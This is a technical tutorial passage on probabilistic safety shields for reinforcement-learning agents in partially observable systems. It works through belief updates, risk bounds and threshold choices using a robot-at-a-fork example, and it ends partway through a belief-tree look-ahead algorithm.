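# Bounded-risk shields for partially observable systems: allowing actions by their estimated chance of failure

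## What the shield does and what it needs to know

A bounded-risk shield is a program that sits between a learning agent and the system it controls. For each action the agent picks, the shield estimates the probability that it will lead to a safety violation, and allows the action only if that probability is below a threshold. In many systems the agent cannot observe the true state. For example, a robot may have only a noisy position sensor, or a drone may not have the positions of other aircraft. The shield must then use a probability distribution over the possible states, and no algorithm can compute the resulting risk exactly in every case. Practical shields approximate the risk, and only some of the approximations preserve the safety guarantee.

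### The learning loop and the hidden state

In reinforcement learning, an agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and over many episodes the agent tries to learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high total reward. The agent has to try an action to find out what it does, and early in training it chooses mostly at random. Engineers can penalise accidents, but the agent receives the penalty only after an accident has happened. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that training does not remove the problem, because an agent that acts on its best current knowledge may still choose an unsafe action.

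The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. That distribution depends only on the current state and action. Könighofer and colleagues use a delivery drone on a grid as their example. When the drone flies north from a certain cell, it reaches the cell above with probability p, and the wind pushes it diagonally into a building with probability 1 − p. The building cell is a bad state, which means that entering it counts as a safety violation. By convention, a run that enters a bad state never leaves it.

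In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), states change as they do in an MDP, but the agent doesn't always see which state it is in. It receives only an observation, whose probability depends on the action and the resulting state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this model from operations research into artificial intelligence, and its notation is still close to the common one.

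Take a small example. A robot stands at a fork, and a hazard lies on the left branch or the right branch, with probability 0.5 each. The hazard does not move. The robot has three actions:

- *Scan* produces a reading, "left" or "right", that names the hazard's side correctly with probability 0.9. Each scan also causes a failure with probability 0.01, whichever side the hazard is on.
- *Go left* ends the run, badly if the hazard is on the left and well otherwise.
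- *Go right* ends the run, badly if the hazard is on the right and well otherwise.

There are four states: hazard left, hazard right, failure (the only bad state) and safely past. The robot notices when a run has ended, but during the run it never sees whether the hazard is on the left or the right.

### Beliefs

Kaelbling and colleagues have the agent keep a belief, written b, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given all actions and observations so far. They call the belief a sufficient statistic because, once the agent has the correct one, no further detail of the past would improve its knowledge of the current state. The agent can therefore store a list of probabilities instead of its full history. If it acted on the latest reading alone, it would lose earlier information, and if it acted on the most probable state, it would ignore how probable that state is.

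After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

Here T is the transition probability and O is the observation probability. The sum uses the old belief to predict how likely each new state is after the action. Multiplying by O then weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator is the overall probability of observing o, and dividing by it makes the probabilities in the new belief add up to 1.

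At the start of the example, b is 0.5 for each side. If the hazard is on the left, the robot survives a scan with probability 0.99 and reads "left" with probability 0.9, which gives 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.4455. If the hazard is on the right, a "left" reading is a mistake, and the product is 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.0495. The two add up to 0.495, so after the robot scans and reads "left", its belief in "hazard left" is 0.4455 / 0.495 = 0.9. The 0.99 cancels because scanning is equally dangerous in both cases, so surviving a scan gives no information about where the hazard is.

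A second "left" moves the belief to 0.9878. A "right" in its place would have moved it back to exactly 0.5. Each "left" multiplies the odds of "hazard left" by 9 and each "right" divides them by 9, so the belief depends only on the lead, which is how many more readings have named one side than the other.

| Lead | Odds for the leading side | Probability that the leading side is wrong | Next scan raises the lead | Next scan lowers the lead | Next scan causes failure |
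|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.812 | 0.178 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 0.0122 | 0.881 | 0.109 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 0.00137 | 0.890 | 0.100 | 0.01 |

When the lead is 0, a scan results in failure with probability 0.01 and otherwise gives one side or the other a lead of 1.

The table is part of a second decision process, the belief MDP, whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, so nothing in this process is hidden. Taking action a in belief b leads, with probability P(o | b, a), to the belief that the update formula yields for o. Methods for ordinary MDPs would therefore apply, except that the belief MDP is usually infinite. Even two states have uncountably many distributions over them. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) explains that a run from a fixed starting belief can reach only countably many of these,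 because each action has finitely many possible observations and so finitely many successor beliefs. The process is certain to be finite only when the POMDP has no cycles, and even then it can be exponentially large.

The fork has a cycle because the robot can scan repeatedly. The lead can be any whole number, so infinitely many beliefs are reachable. A cap of n scans would reduce these to 2n + 1, from a lead of n for the left to a lead of n for the right. The example is unusually simple because a single number is enough to identify each belief. In most POMDPs, the reachable beliefs are spread through a space with nearly as many dimensions as there are states.

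### What a shield is

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history of the run and the agent's latest choice, and returns the choice the system will carry out, which may differ from the agent's. A "choice" can be a distribution over actions, since many learned policies randomize. The function does not depend on the agent's policy, so the same shield can be used with an untrained network, a trained one or a hand-written controller. In a POMDP, the history consists of actions and observations, and the belief can replace it when estimating how risky the next action is.

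A shield that replaces actions in this way is a post-shield. At the start of the example, a post-shield might receive "go left" from the agent and impose "scan" instead. The imposed action is called the fallback action. A pre-shield acts before the decision by offering a set of allowed actions, here perhaps only "scan", from which the agent picks. Converting one form into the other is easy in principle. Heck and colleagues build a pre-shield from a post-shield by allowing the actions that the post-shield would leave unchanged. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield also requires a fallback, for which they restrict the agent to the actions that minimize the risk.

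In practice, the choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield mostly depends on the learning algorithm. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, and a pre-shield is simple to add to these. A post-shield works with any algorithm because it only overwrites the output, but it can disrupt learning if the implementation credits rewards to the wrong action. For example, if the agent chooses "go left" and the shield replaces it with "scan", the reward should be credited to "scan", not "go left".

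Both forms need a model, a description of the environment written or estimated beforehand, because the shield has to look ahead. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that the guarantee is always relative to the model, so if the model omits something that matters for safety, the shield gives no protection against it. The model doesn't have to cover everything, though. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which treats fully observable MDPs, assumes only that the safety dynamics are known, meaning the part of the environment's behaviour that bears on reaching a bad state. Rewards can stay unknown, and so can any feature that doesn't affect safety, which for a drone might be the temperature or the address on the parcel.

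At the fork, the shield's designer needs the starting probability of 0.5, the scanner's accuracy of 0.9, the failure rate of 0.01 and the list of bad outcomes. The designer doesn't need to know what the robot gains by getting past. The values of these inputs matter. If the scanner were right only 80 percent of the time, a lead of 2 would leave a 0.059 chance of being wrong, nearly five times the value in the table.

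### Shields that tolerate no risk

Much of the work on shields for POMDPs avoids these numbers by requiring zero risk. The shield must then rule out every possible path to a bad state, whether the path has probability 0.3 or 0.0003, so it matters only which states are possible. The set of states to which a belief gives positive probability is called its belief support, and two beliefs with the same support are either both safe in this strict sense or both unsafe. There are finitely many supports, so the infinite belief MDP can be reduced to a finite one.

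*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) builds a shield on this fact. The agent must reach a goal state with probability one and enter a bad state with probability zero. A support is winning if some policy meets both requirements from it. The shield allows an action only if every support that could result lies in a computed set of winning supports, called the winning region. Any policy that follows the shield avoids the bad states. If the policy also keeps trying every allowed action, as a randomizing learner does, it eventually reaches the goal.

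The computation needs only the graph of the POMDP, which shows which transitions and observations are possible. However, the number of supports grows exponentially with the number of states, and deciding whether a given belief is winning is EXPTIME-complete. Junges and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using a satisfiability solver to search for simple winning policies and reuse those it had already found. The search may miss some winning supports, which restricts the agent more than necessary but does not make it less safe. It worked on POMDPs with billions of supports.

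Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, then combined these shields with deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents with five learning algorithms in six grid worlds, where the agent had to find a target among traps or moving robots. For the algorithm REINFORCE they counted violations across 5,000 episodes, at most one per episode, and averaged over the six worlds:

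| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem, provided the simulator behaves as the shield's model does, and are weak evidence of how a robot would perform in a real building. The other findings are more informative. Giving the agent the current support as an extra input, without blocking any actions, did not make it safe. Blocking also sped up learning in most of the worlds, because shielded episodes last long enough for the agent to reach the reward. In a maze of traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps, but with the shield it reached the goal after about 47. An agent that had learned with a shield kept most of its good behavior when the shield was gradually removed.

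Large models remained difficult to handle, and later work addressed this by dividing them into parts. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, used support-based shields with a planner that learns no policy in advance. At every step it simulates thousands of possible futures, starting from a random sample of the states the system might be in. The planner entered unsafe states in every test model without a shield, but never did with one in ten runs per model. Where the winning region for a whole model took more than the permitted hour to compute, they computed regions for parts of it, such as the single rooms of a building, and so handled a model with 1.2 million states. Dividing a model can make the shield reject safe states. In one of their grids, the room-by-room computation rejects a cell that the full computation accepts, because it misses a safe route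 back through the neighbouring room. The safety guarantee is also incomplete, because the planner checks the support of its sample, which can miss an unlikely state from which the chosen action is dangerous.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, applied the same idea to learning agents by giving each submodel its own shield and permitting only actions that every shield allows. This cut the computation from 598 seconds to 55 on an obstacle course with 101 states. In the pursuit task where their table lists the full model size, the largest model went from 9,690 states to 49,235, about a factor of five, which is a more modest gain than the two orders of magnitude they describe. Violations stayed at zero. Agents with separate shields reached the goal in 75 percent of training runs, compared with 90 percent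 for agents with a single shield, but both reached it 95 percent of the time after training.

### Why zero is too strict

All these shields treat a belief of 0.5 and a belief of 0.9986 the same way, as long as the same states remain possible. At the fork, this means the zero-risk shield can't certify any action. The scanner can always be wrong, so after any number of readings the support still includes both sides. Going left or right might therefore end in the hazard, and scanning fails one time in a hundred, so every action has a possible path to the bad state. The winning region is not empty, because a robot that knew for certain the hazard was on the left could go right with no risk. But no run from the starting belief reaches that certainty.

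Either of the scanner's defects would cause trouble on its own. If the scanner were perfectly accurate but still had the 0.01 failure rate, the shield would block its first use. If it were harmless but 90 percent accurate, the robot could scan forever without breaking the rule against bad states, but the shield would never let it move on.

Doubt can also persist in settings other than the fork. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells in which each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. After two moves east without seeing the goal, the robot assigns probability 0.736 to the eastern end but still cannot rule out any of the three non-goal cells. Carr and colleagues found a milder case in *Evade*, the grid world in which the agent flees a faster robot. There the shield mostly blocked moves with a very small chance of collision. Unshielded agents that made those moves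 rarely came to harm, so the shield improved their reward only marginally.

Deleting improbable transitions from the model lets a zero-risk shield allow many actions, but the model is then false. For parts that fail rarely but with grave results, such as sensors, Könighofer and colleagues reject both ignoring the failures and assuming that the part always fails. They keep the probabilities in the model and limit the risk that the shield allows. In one of their experiments, a drone has to deliver a parcel past buildings in a wind that displaces it 5 percent of the time, and the shield limits the probability of a crash within the next 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Violations fell as the limit fell. But the drones with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the zero-risk drone, which flew the long way round the building. The experiment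 supports thresholds in general, but it used a single grid and did not test them with hidden state, because the drone could see its own position.

Thresholds are a recent development for systems with hidden states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) still listed the restriction to almost-sure safety as a limitation of existing POMDP shields. With a threshold, written λ, the probabilities in the belief matter again. Going right has a 10 percent chance of failure after a lead of 1 for "hazard left", and about a one in seven hundred chance after a lead of 3. A threshold also brings back the need for exact transition probabilities and an infinite belief MDP, which support-based shields had avoided.

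It also leaves open which probability the threshold should apply to. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) starts from a shield for fully visible states and permits an action only if, under every belief consistent with the history, that shield would allow the action with at least a chosen probability. With the fork's exact numbers and a required probability of 0.95, "go right" fails the test at a lead of 1, where the belief is 0.9, and passes at a lead of 2, where it is 0.988. This test limits the chance of misjudging the present state, which differs from the chance of ever reaching a bad state. For "scan", the chance of ever reaching a bad state includes whatever the robot risks after the scan.

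## Choosing the probability to bound and the side on which to err

Most of the danger in scanning at the fork comes after the scan. The scan itself fails one time in a hundred, but the robot must still choose a branch afterwards, with whatever doubt remains. A shield may count only the immediate risk or also some or all of the later risk. Depending on that choice, the failure probability it assigns to "scan" at the even belief ranges from 0 to 0.109, so the choice can determine whether a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 allows the scan. A designer has to decide which probability the threshold limits. In larger systems the shield can only bound this probability, so the designer also has to know whether each bound lies above or below the true value.

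### Failure now and failure soon

The cheapest quantity to compute is the probability that the action fails immediately. For an action a and a belief b it is

$$r(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s) \sum_{s' \text{ bad}} T(s' \mid s, a)$$

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this formula in a planner for POMDPs with a limit on the failure probability. At the even belief, the formula gives 0.01 for "scan" and 0.5 for either branch.

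A limit on r alone can't stop the agent from entering a situation where every way out is dangerous. For example, a drone takes no risk when it turns into a dead-end street, even if it can't leave safely. At the fork, a limit of 0.03 on r allows "scan" at every belief, however often the robot has scanned, even though the probability of at least one failure in a hundred scans is 0.63.

A longer horizon catches some of these cases. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) use the time before the agent's next decision to compute, for each action, the smallest possible probability of a violation within the next k steps. They tested the method on a two-player version of Snake. They warn that if k is too small, the agent may reach a situation in which every action is dangerous, and they recommend a k larger than the number of steps between neighbouring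 decisions.

For "scan" at the even belief, the smallest probability of failure within three actions is 0.0297. The robot achieves it by scanning three times, which postpones the choice of branch until after the horizon. With four actions the minimum is 0.0332, because the robot now does better to choose a branch if the first two readings agree. This minimum never falls as the horizon grows, so a finite horizon can only underestimate the risk.

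For some systems, only a finite horizon makes sense. If the robot had to keep scanning forever, it would eventually fail with probability 1, so no threshold below 1 could separate good actions from bad ones. Runs at the fork do end, so it is reasonable there to consider the probability of failure at any point in the run.

### Failure ever, under the safest later behaviour

The minimal risk V(b) is the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from belief b, over all policies that use only observations. The action risk Q(b,a) is the probability of ever reaching a bad state if the agent takes a at b and follows the safest policy afterwards. If b′ is the belief after action a and observation o, and the agent notices failures, then

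$$Q(b,a) = r(b,a) + \sum_{o} P(o, \text{no failure} \mid b,a)\, V(b'), \qquad V(b) = \min_a Q(b,a)$$

Heck and colleagues define the same two quantities for systems with visible states. So does *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), which brought probabilistic thresholds into shielding.

Q(b,a) assumes the safest possible behaviour after action a. A learning agent often behaves otherwise, but the assumption is reasonable because the shield stays in place and can impose the safest action at any later step. Q(b,a) is therefore the risk that nobody can avoid once the agent has taken a. Assuming the worst later behaviour would be useless here, because the robot could go on scanning until it failed, so every scan would have a failure probability of 1 and the shield would block it. Q(b,a) leaves out any avoidable risk the agent takes later,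 so an agent that takes a little of it at every step can exceed λ over a whole run unless the shield also tracks the total.

The fork is small enough to solve exactly. Write x for the minimal risk at the even belief and y for the minimal risk at a lead of one. Suppose that the safest policy scans until the lead is two and then takes the branch away from the suspected hazard. At the even belief, the scan fails with probability 0.01 and otherwise produces a lead of one:

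$$x = 0.01 + 0.99\,y$$

At a lead of one, the scan again fails with probability 0.01. If it succeeds, the new reading agrees with the lead with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The robot then has a lead of two, chooses a branch and is wrong with probability 0.0122, which contributes 0.82 × 0.0122 = 0.01. With probability 0.18 the reading disagrees and the robot is back at the even belief:

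$$y = 0.01 + 0.99\,(0.01 + 0.18\,x)$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.029701 + 0.176418x, so x = 0.0361 and y = 0.0263.

No other policy has a lower chance of failure. At a lead of three or more, choosing a branch fails with probability at most 0.0014, while another scan alone has a 0.01 chance of failure. At a lead of two, choosing a branch fails with probability 0.0122, compared with 0.0141 for scanning again and then following the best policy. Choosing a branch fails with probability 0.1 at a lead of one and 0.5 at a lead of zero, far more than scanning. The values therefore satisfy the equations for V at every belief the robot can reach. They are also the only solution, because a robot that never stops scanning is certain to fail.

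| Lead | Q of "scan" | Q of the branch away from the suspected hazard | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0361 | 0.5 | 0.0361 |
| 1 | 0.0263 | 0.1 | 0.0263 |
| 2 | 0.0141 | 0.0122 | 0.0122 |
| 3 | 0.0114 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |

With λ = 0.05, the shield always allows at least one action. At leads of zero and one it allows only "scan", and from a lead of two it also allows the branch away from the suspected hazard.

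With λ = 0.03, no action passes at the even belief, so the run can't start. Better computation can't help, because the values in the table are exact and no policy for the fork has a risk as low as 0.03. If the first scan were allowed anyway, "scan" would pass at the resulting lead of one, but with probability 0.178 it would return the robot to the even belief, where it would be stuck again. A designer can detect this problem in advance by comparing V at the starting belief with λ.

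Jansen and colleagues avoid stuck runs by making the threshold relative. Their shield allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a factor δ between 0 and 1, is no larger than the minimal risk in that state, so the safest action always passes. With δ = 0.5, this rule would block "scan" at a lead of three, where its risk of 0.0114 is about eight times the minimum, but allow an action with a risk of 0.6 wherever the minimum was 0.3. A relative threshold limits how much riskier an action may be than the safest one, without limiting the risk itself. It therefore suits a designer who mainly wants the shield to leave the agent some choice everywhere.

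### A fixed fallback policy, or a fully informed shield

Finding the safest policy is the hard part of computing Q. A shield can avoid it by fixing a backup policy in advance and estimating the probability of failure if that policy takes over after the agent's action. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) does this for systems with random disturbances. It checks whether the backup policy has a high probability of keeping the system in safe states for T steps and leaving it in a designated set at the end.

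The result depends heavily on the backup policy. If the backup at the fork takes the branch away from the side indicated by the last reading, "scan" at the even belief has a risk of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109, and a threshold of 0.05 blocks it. A backup that scans until the lead is three gives 0.0381, and the safest policy gives 0.0361. No backup can give a risk below Q, because Q uses the best one. The shield may block more than it needs to, but it always has a backup that achieves the risk it has computed.

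*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* takes another shortcut. It tests an action using the total probability that the belief assigns to states where a fully informed shield would allow it. This avoids computing a shield directly over beliefs, which scales poorly when the perception probabilities are uncertain. In the paper's main construction, the fully informed shield allows an action if the next state lies in a certified set with probability at least γ. If the belief assigns probability β to states where that shield allows the action, the next state lies in the set with probability at least βγ, which is about 0.94 when the two values are 0.95 and 0.99.

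At the fork, a robot that could see the hazard would risk 0.01 by scanning and nothing afterwards. A fully informed shield with λ = 0.03 would therefore allow "scan" in both hidden states. The belief's total weight on these states is 1, so "scan" gets a perfect score, even though every policy that starts with it has a total risk of at least 0.0361. The test leaves out the risk from still being uncertain later, which is most of the risk at the fork.

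The table compares the quantities at the even belief. The score in the last row is the weight on states where the informed shield would block the action, so that a low number is good in every row.

| Quantity | "Scan" | Either branch | Does "scan" pass at 0.05? | At 0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on this action | 0.01 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Failure within three actions, safest behaviour | 0.0297 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
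| Failure ever, safest behaviour (Q) | 0.0361 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Failure ever, if the robot follows the next reading | 0.109 | 0.5 | no | no |
| Failure ever, if the state becomes known after the action | 0.01 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Weight on states where an informed shield would block | 0 | 0.5 | yes | yes |

They agree on the branches, because choosing a branch ends the run, but differ on the information-gathering action. For a system with hidden states, Q seems the right default, since it includes both the risk the agent takes to learn something and the risk that remains afterwards.

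### Whether the agent notices a failure

The robot at the fork can tell when a run has ended. If it is still choosing actions, it hasn't failed, so its belief gives the failure state probability zero. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, similarly argue that a robot still operating in a continuous space must have been safe before its next action. Their planner represents the belief by a sample of possible states. Before each update, it deletes the unsafe states and draws from the rest to restore the sample's size.

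Some failures are silent. Suppose a bad scan damaged the robot without any sign, and the scanner kept working as before. The robot could then learn nothing about the damage from the readings, and after n scans it would have to assign failure a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ. After one "left" and one "right", the two sides are equally likely again, but the robot also assigns probability 0.0199 to failure. The risk of "scan" is now 0.0199 + 0.9801 × 0.0361 = 0.0552. With λ = 0.05, the shield blocks the scan, although it would allow it if the robot could see that it was undamaged.

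The minimal risk at the start is 0.0361 whether failures are visible or silent. Detecting a failure doesn't help the robot avoid it, since no action can undo it, and a robot with silent failures can follow the same policy by acting as if it had survived. Later tests leave out the risk that the robot has already survived if failures are visible, but that risk stays in the belief if they are silent. A shield that deletes the failure state from the belief in the silent case will therefore understate the risk.

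Surviving one danger can also change the probability of failing later. *ConstrainedZero* combines an immediate failure probability p with a later one p′ as p + (1 − p)p′, which Moss and colleagues derive by assuming that the two failures are independent. The equation x = 0.01 + 0.99y has the same form but doesn't need that assumption, because y is the risk given that the scan succeeded. For example, a robot might have to pass two doors, exactly one of which has a trap, with either door equally likely. Each door is dangerous with probability 0.5, so assuming independence gives a total risk of 0.75. The true risk is 1, because a robot that survives the first door will meet the trap at the second.

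Moss and colleagues can also multiply the later term by a discount factor to control how much the future counts. A factor of 0.5 would reduce the score of "scan" from 0.0361 to 0.0230, so it would pass at λ = 0.03. Bork and colleagues reject discounting for some safety analyses because it understates the probability of failures that happen after many steps.

### Why uncertainty raises the minimal risk

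A POMDP with more than a handful of states can't be solved by writing down two equations, so the shield has to work with bounds on V and Q. The shape of V determines whether many of these are upper or lower bounds.

Take any fixed policy π that chooses actions from the observations it receives from now on. Let α(s) be the probability that π ever reaches a bad state if the hidden state is now s. The policy can't see s, so it follows the same rule whichever state is the true one, and its risk at belief b is the weighted average

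$$R_\pi(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s)$$

This is linear in b. The list of values α(s) is the policy's alpha-vector. For "go right" at the fork, α(s) is 0 if the hazard is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. For the policy that starts from an even count and scans until the lead is two, α(s) is 0.0361 in both cases.

Now take a belief that is a mixture of two others, b = t·b₁ + (1 − t)·b₂, with t between 0 and 1. For every policy π,

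$$R_\pi(b) = t\,R_\pi(b_1) + (1-t)\,R_\pi(b_2) \;\ge\; t\,V(b_1) + (1-t)\,V(b_2)$$

because no policy can do better than V at b₁ or at b₂. The right-hand side doesn't depend on π, so the inequality also holds for the lowest risk over all policies:

$$V(b) \;\ge\; t\,V(b_1) + (1-t)\,V(b_2)$$

A function with this property is concave. The proof, restricted to policies that begin with a, also shows that Q(b,a) is concave in b.

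The even belief at the fork is halfway between a lead of one for the left and a lead of one for the right. The minimal risk is 0.0263 at each of those two beliefs and 0.0361 at the even belief. The risk is higher at the even belief because the robot has to use one policy for both cases, whereas if it were told which of the two beliefs to hold, it could choose a different policy for each.

Taking this idea to its limit gives the bound from assuming full observability. Imagine that the agent learns the true state immediately after its next action and sees every later state too. It could ignore the extra information, so its minimal risk can't be higher than before. If Q*(s,a) is the action risk in the fully visible system, then

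$$Q(b,a) \;\ge\; \sum_s b(s)\,Q^*(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is easy to compute because it requires only a standard calculation on the finite set of states. For "scan" at the even belief, it is 0.01, as in the table above. If the agent learns the state before acting, the bound on V is even lower. It is 0 at the fork, because a robot that knows where the hazard is takes the other branch.

The bound is exact for the two branches but poor for "scan", and this is probably the general pattern. A fully informed agent doesn't need to gather information, so the bound leaves out the risk of gathering it. The bound works best in systems where the agent soon finds out where it is anyway.

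### Allowing, blocking and not knowing

Suppose that a shield has computed a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the action risk, so that L ≤ Q(b,a) ≤ U. There are three possible verdicts:

- If U ≤ λ, the true risk is at most λ, and the shield can allow the action.
- If L > λ, the true risk exceeds λ, and the shield can block the action knowing that it has blocked nothing acceptable.
- If L ≤ λ < U, the action is undecided.

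A fixed policy supplies an upper bound, because the safest policy does at least as well. Full observability and finite horizons supply lower bounds. At the even belief, these produce the following verdicts:

| Action and source of the bounds | L | U | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Scan": state known afterwards; follow the next reading | 0.01 | 0.109 | undecided | undecided |
| "Scan": failure within four actions; scan until the lead is three | 0.0332 | 0.0381 | allow | block |
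| Either branch | 0.5 | 0.5 | block | block |

The tighter bounds settle both cases without anyone having to know that the true value is 0.0361.

A common mistake is to allow an action because an estimate that tends to be too low puts its risk under the threshold. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, with a risk limit of 2/3. A search algorithm explores some of the possible futures and counts the rest as safe. If it runs out of time, it may choose a policy whose estimated risk is 1/4 but whose true risk is at least 3/4. Their own algorithm keeps an upper bound on the risk, which starts at 1 and falls only as simulations find enough futures that end well.

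The algorithm in that example, from *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016), uses the low estimate to discard branches of the search that are too risky. This is sound because if an underestimate exceeds the limit, the true risk does too. The estimate is misleading only when the search stops early and someone reads it as a guarantee that the risk is within the limit.

The sound choice is to block undecided actions, but the shield then also blocks some acceptable actions and may get stuck where an exact shield would not. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts these drawbacks for systems whose states are visible but whose transition probabilities are uncertain. It computes an upper bound on the violation probability of the best policy under the worst transition probabilities that the uncertainty permits, and requires this bound to be within the threshold at the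 start.

Upper bounds at different beliefs must also be compatible. Suppose the shield has a correct bound of 0.04 for V at the even belief, but only 0.1 at a lead of one, from choosing a branch immediately. Computing the bound for "scan" from the next belief then gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109. With λ = 0.05, the shield can't certify any action, even though the best one has a risk of at most 0.04. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses inductive upper bounds, for which some action in every state keeps the expected bound at the next state no higher than the current bound. The risks of a single fixed policy have this property, since the policy's own next action preserves its risk on average.

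If there is time, the shield can keep computing until the lower and upper bounds on an action's risk are both on the same side of λ. This fails if the true risk is exactly λ, and it can take too long if the risk is close to λ. When time runs out, the shield can impose the action with the smallest upper bound as a fallback, and it should record that this action's risk may exceed λ.

Some shields allow undecided actions on purpose. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) consider an action with a risk between 10 and 30 percent and a limit of 20 percent. Their "robust" shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it. They have a reason to consider the optimistic shield, because their intervals are wide for lack of data about the transitions,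 and an agent that may not try anything never collects more. That reason doesn't apply when the model is known and the interval is wide only because the computation is unfinished. Narrowing the interval then takes more computation, and letting the robot take the risk doesn't help.

When every action fails the test, Brorholt and colleagues allow those whose safety probability is within a margin κ of the best available. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar margin where no action meets the threshold. With λ = 0.03 and κ = 0.01, such a rule would let the robot scan at the even belief. Moss and colleagues instead adjust the threshold during the search. Both methods keep the system moving but give up the original guarantee at that step, so the designer should know how often this happens. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception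 Agents* assumes in its safety theorem that the system never reaches a stuck state. It notes that with a fixed look-ahead, the shield in some systems allows actions that are certain to end in a stuck state. Changing the look-ahead or the threshold changes how likely this is.

### Bounds that change places

Much of the work on bounding probabilities in POMDPs concerns the highest probability of reaching some set of states. Bork and colleagues ask whether every policy keeps the probability of a bad state below a limit, which is the right question if the policy belongs to an intruder. The highest risk over all policies is a maximum of linear functions and is therefore convex, as they prove. For a shield, the policy belongs to the defender, and the minimum is concave. Several familiar bounds then lie on the other side of the truth:

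| Way of computing the bound | Bound on the highest risk | Bound on the lowest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one fixed policy | lower | upper |
| Assume that the state is visible from now on | upper | lower |
| Average the exact values at surrounding beliefs | upper | lower |
| Count unexplored futures as failures | upper | upper |
| Count unexplored futures as safe | lower | lower |

Bork and colleagues use the formula in the second row to get an upper bound less pessimistic than 1 for the parts of the belief MDP that they don't explore. In a shield, the same formula would replace the true value of 0.0361 at the even belief with a lower bound of 0. The third row shows why interpolating between grid points needs care. In the last two rows, the direction of the error stays the same because counting a future as a failure can only raise the result and counting it as safe can only lower it.

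Existing tools are still useful if the designer first restates minimal risk as an expected reward. Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, compute lower bounds on the highest expected reward and note that negating all rewards turns maximization into minimization. If entering a bad state earns a reward of −1 and everything else earns 0, the highest expected reward is −V(b). A lower bound of −0.04 on this reward means that the minimal risk is at most 0.04, and a shield needs this kind of upper bound on risk to allow an action.

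*Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) computes lower and upper bounds on the highest probability of reaching a target. If the target is a state from which failure is impossible, such as "safely past" at the fork, a lower bound of 0.96 means some policy fails with probability at most 0.04. The upper bound is harder to use. At the fork, every run ends either safely past or in failure, so an upper bound of 0.97 would mean a minimal risk of at least 0.03. If the robot can instead stand still forever without danger, the minimal risk is 0 however hard the target is to reach, and a shield that treated the remaining 0.03 as risk would block harmless actions.

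## Unfolding the belief tree to a finite depth

The most direct way to bound Q is to look ahead a fixed number of actions, h, and assume a value for everything that happens later. The possible futures form a tree whose root is the current belief. Each belief branches into the available actions, and each action branches into the observations that can follow it. The leaves are the beliefs where the look-ahead stops, and the values assumed there determine whether a shield can safely rely on the result.

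### The algorithm

To assess the actions at belief b, a shield can proceed as follows:

1. For each action a, compute the immediate failure probability r(b,a). For each observation that can follow, compute its probability and the new belief.
2. If the tree already contains an equal belief at the same depth, link to it instead of adding a copy.
3. Expand the new beliefs in the same way until the tree is h actions deep. Stop early wherever the run has ended safely, since the risk there is 0.
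4. Assign each leaf a value between 0 and 1 that stands for the minimal risk from there.
5. Work back towards the root with the equations for Q and V, so that each belief takes the smallest value among its actions.

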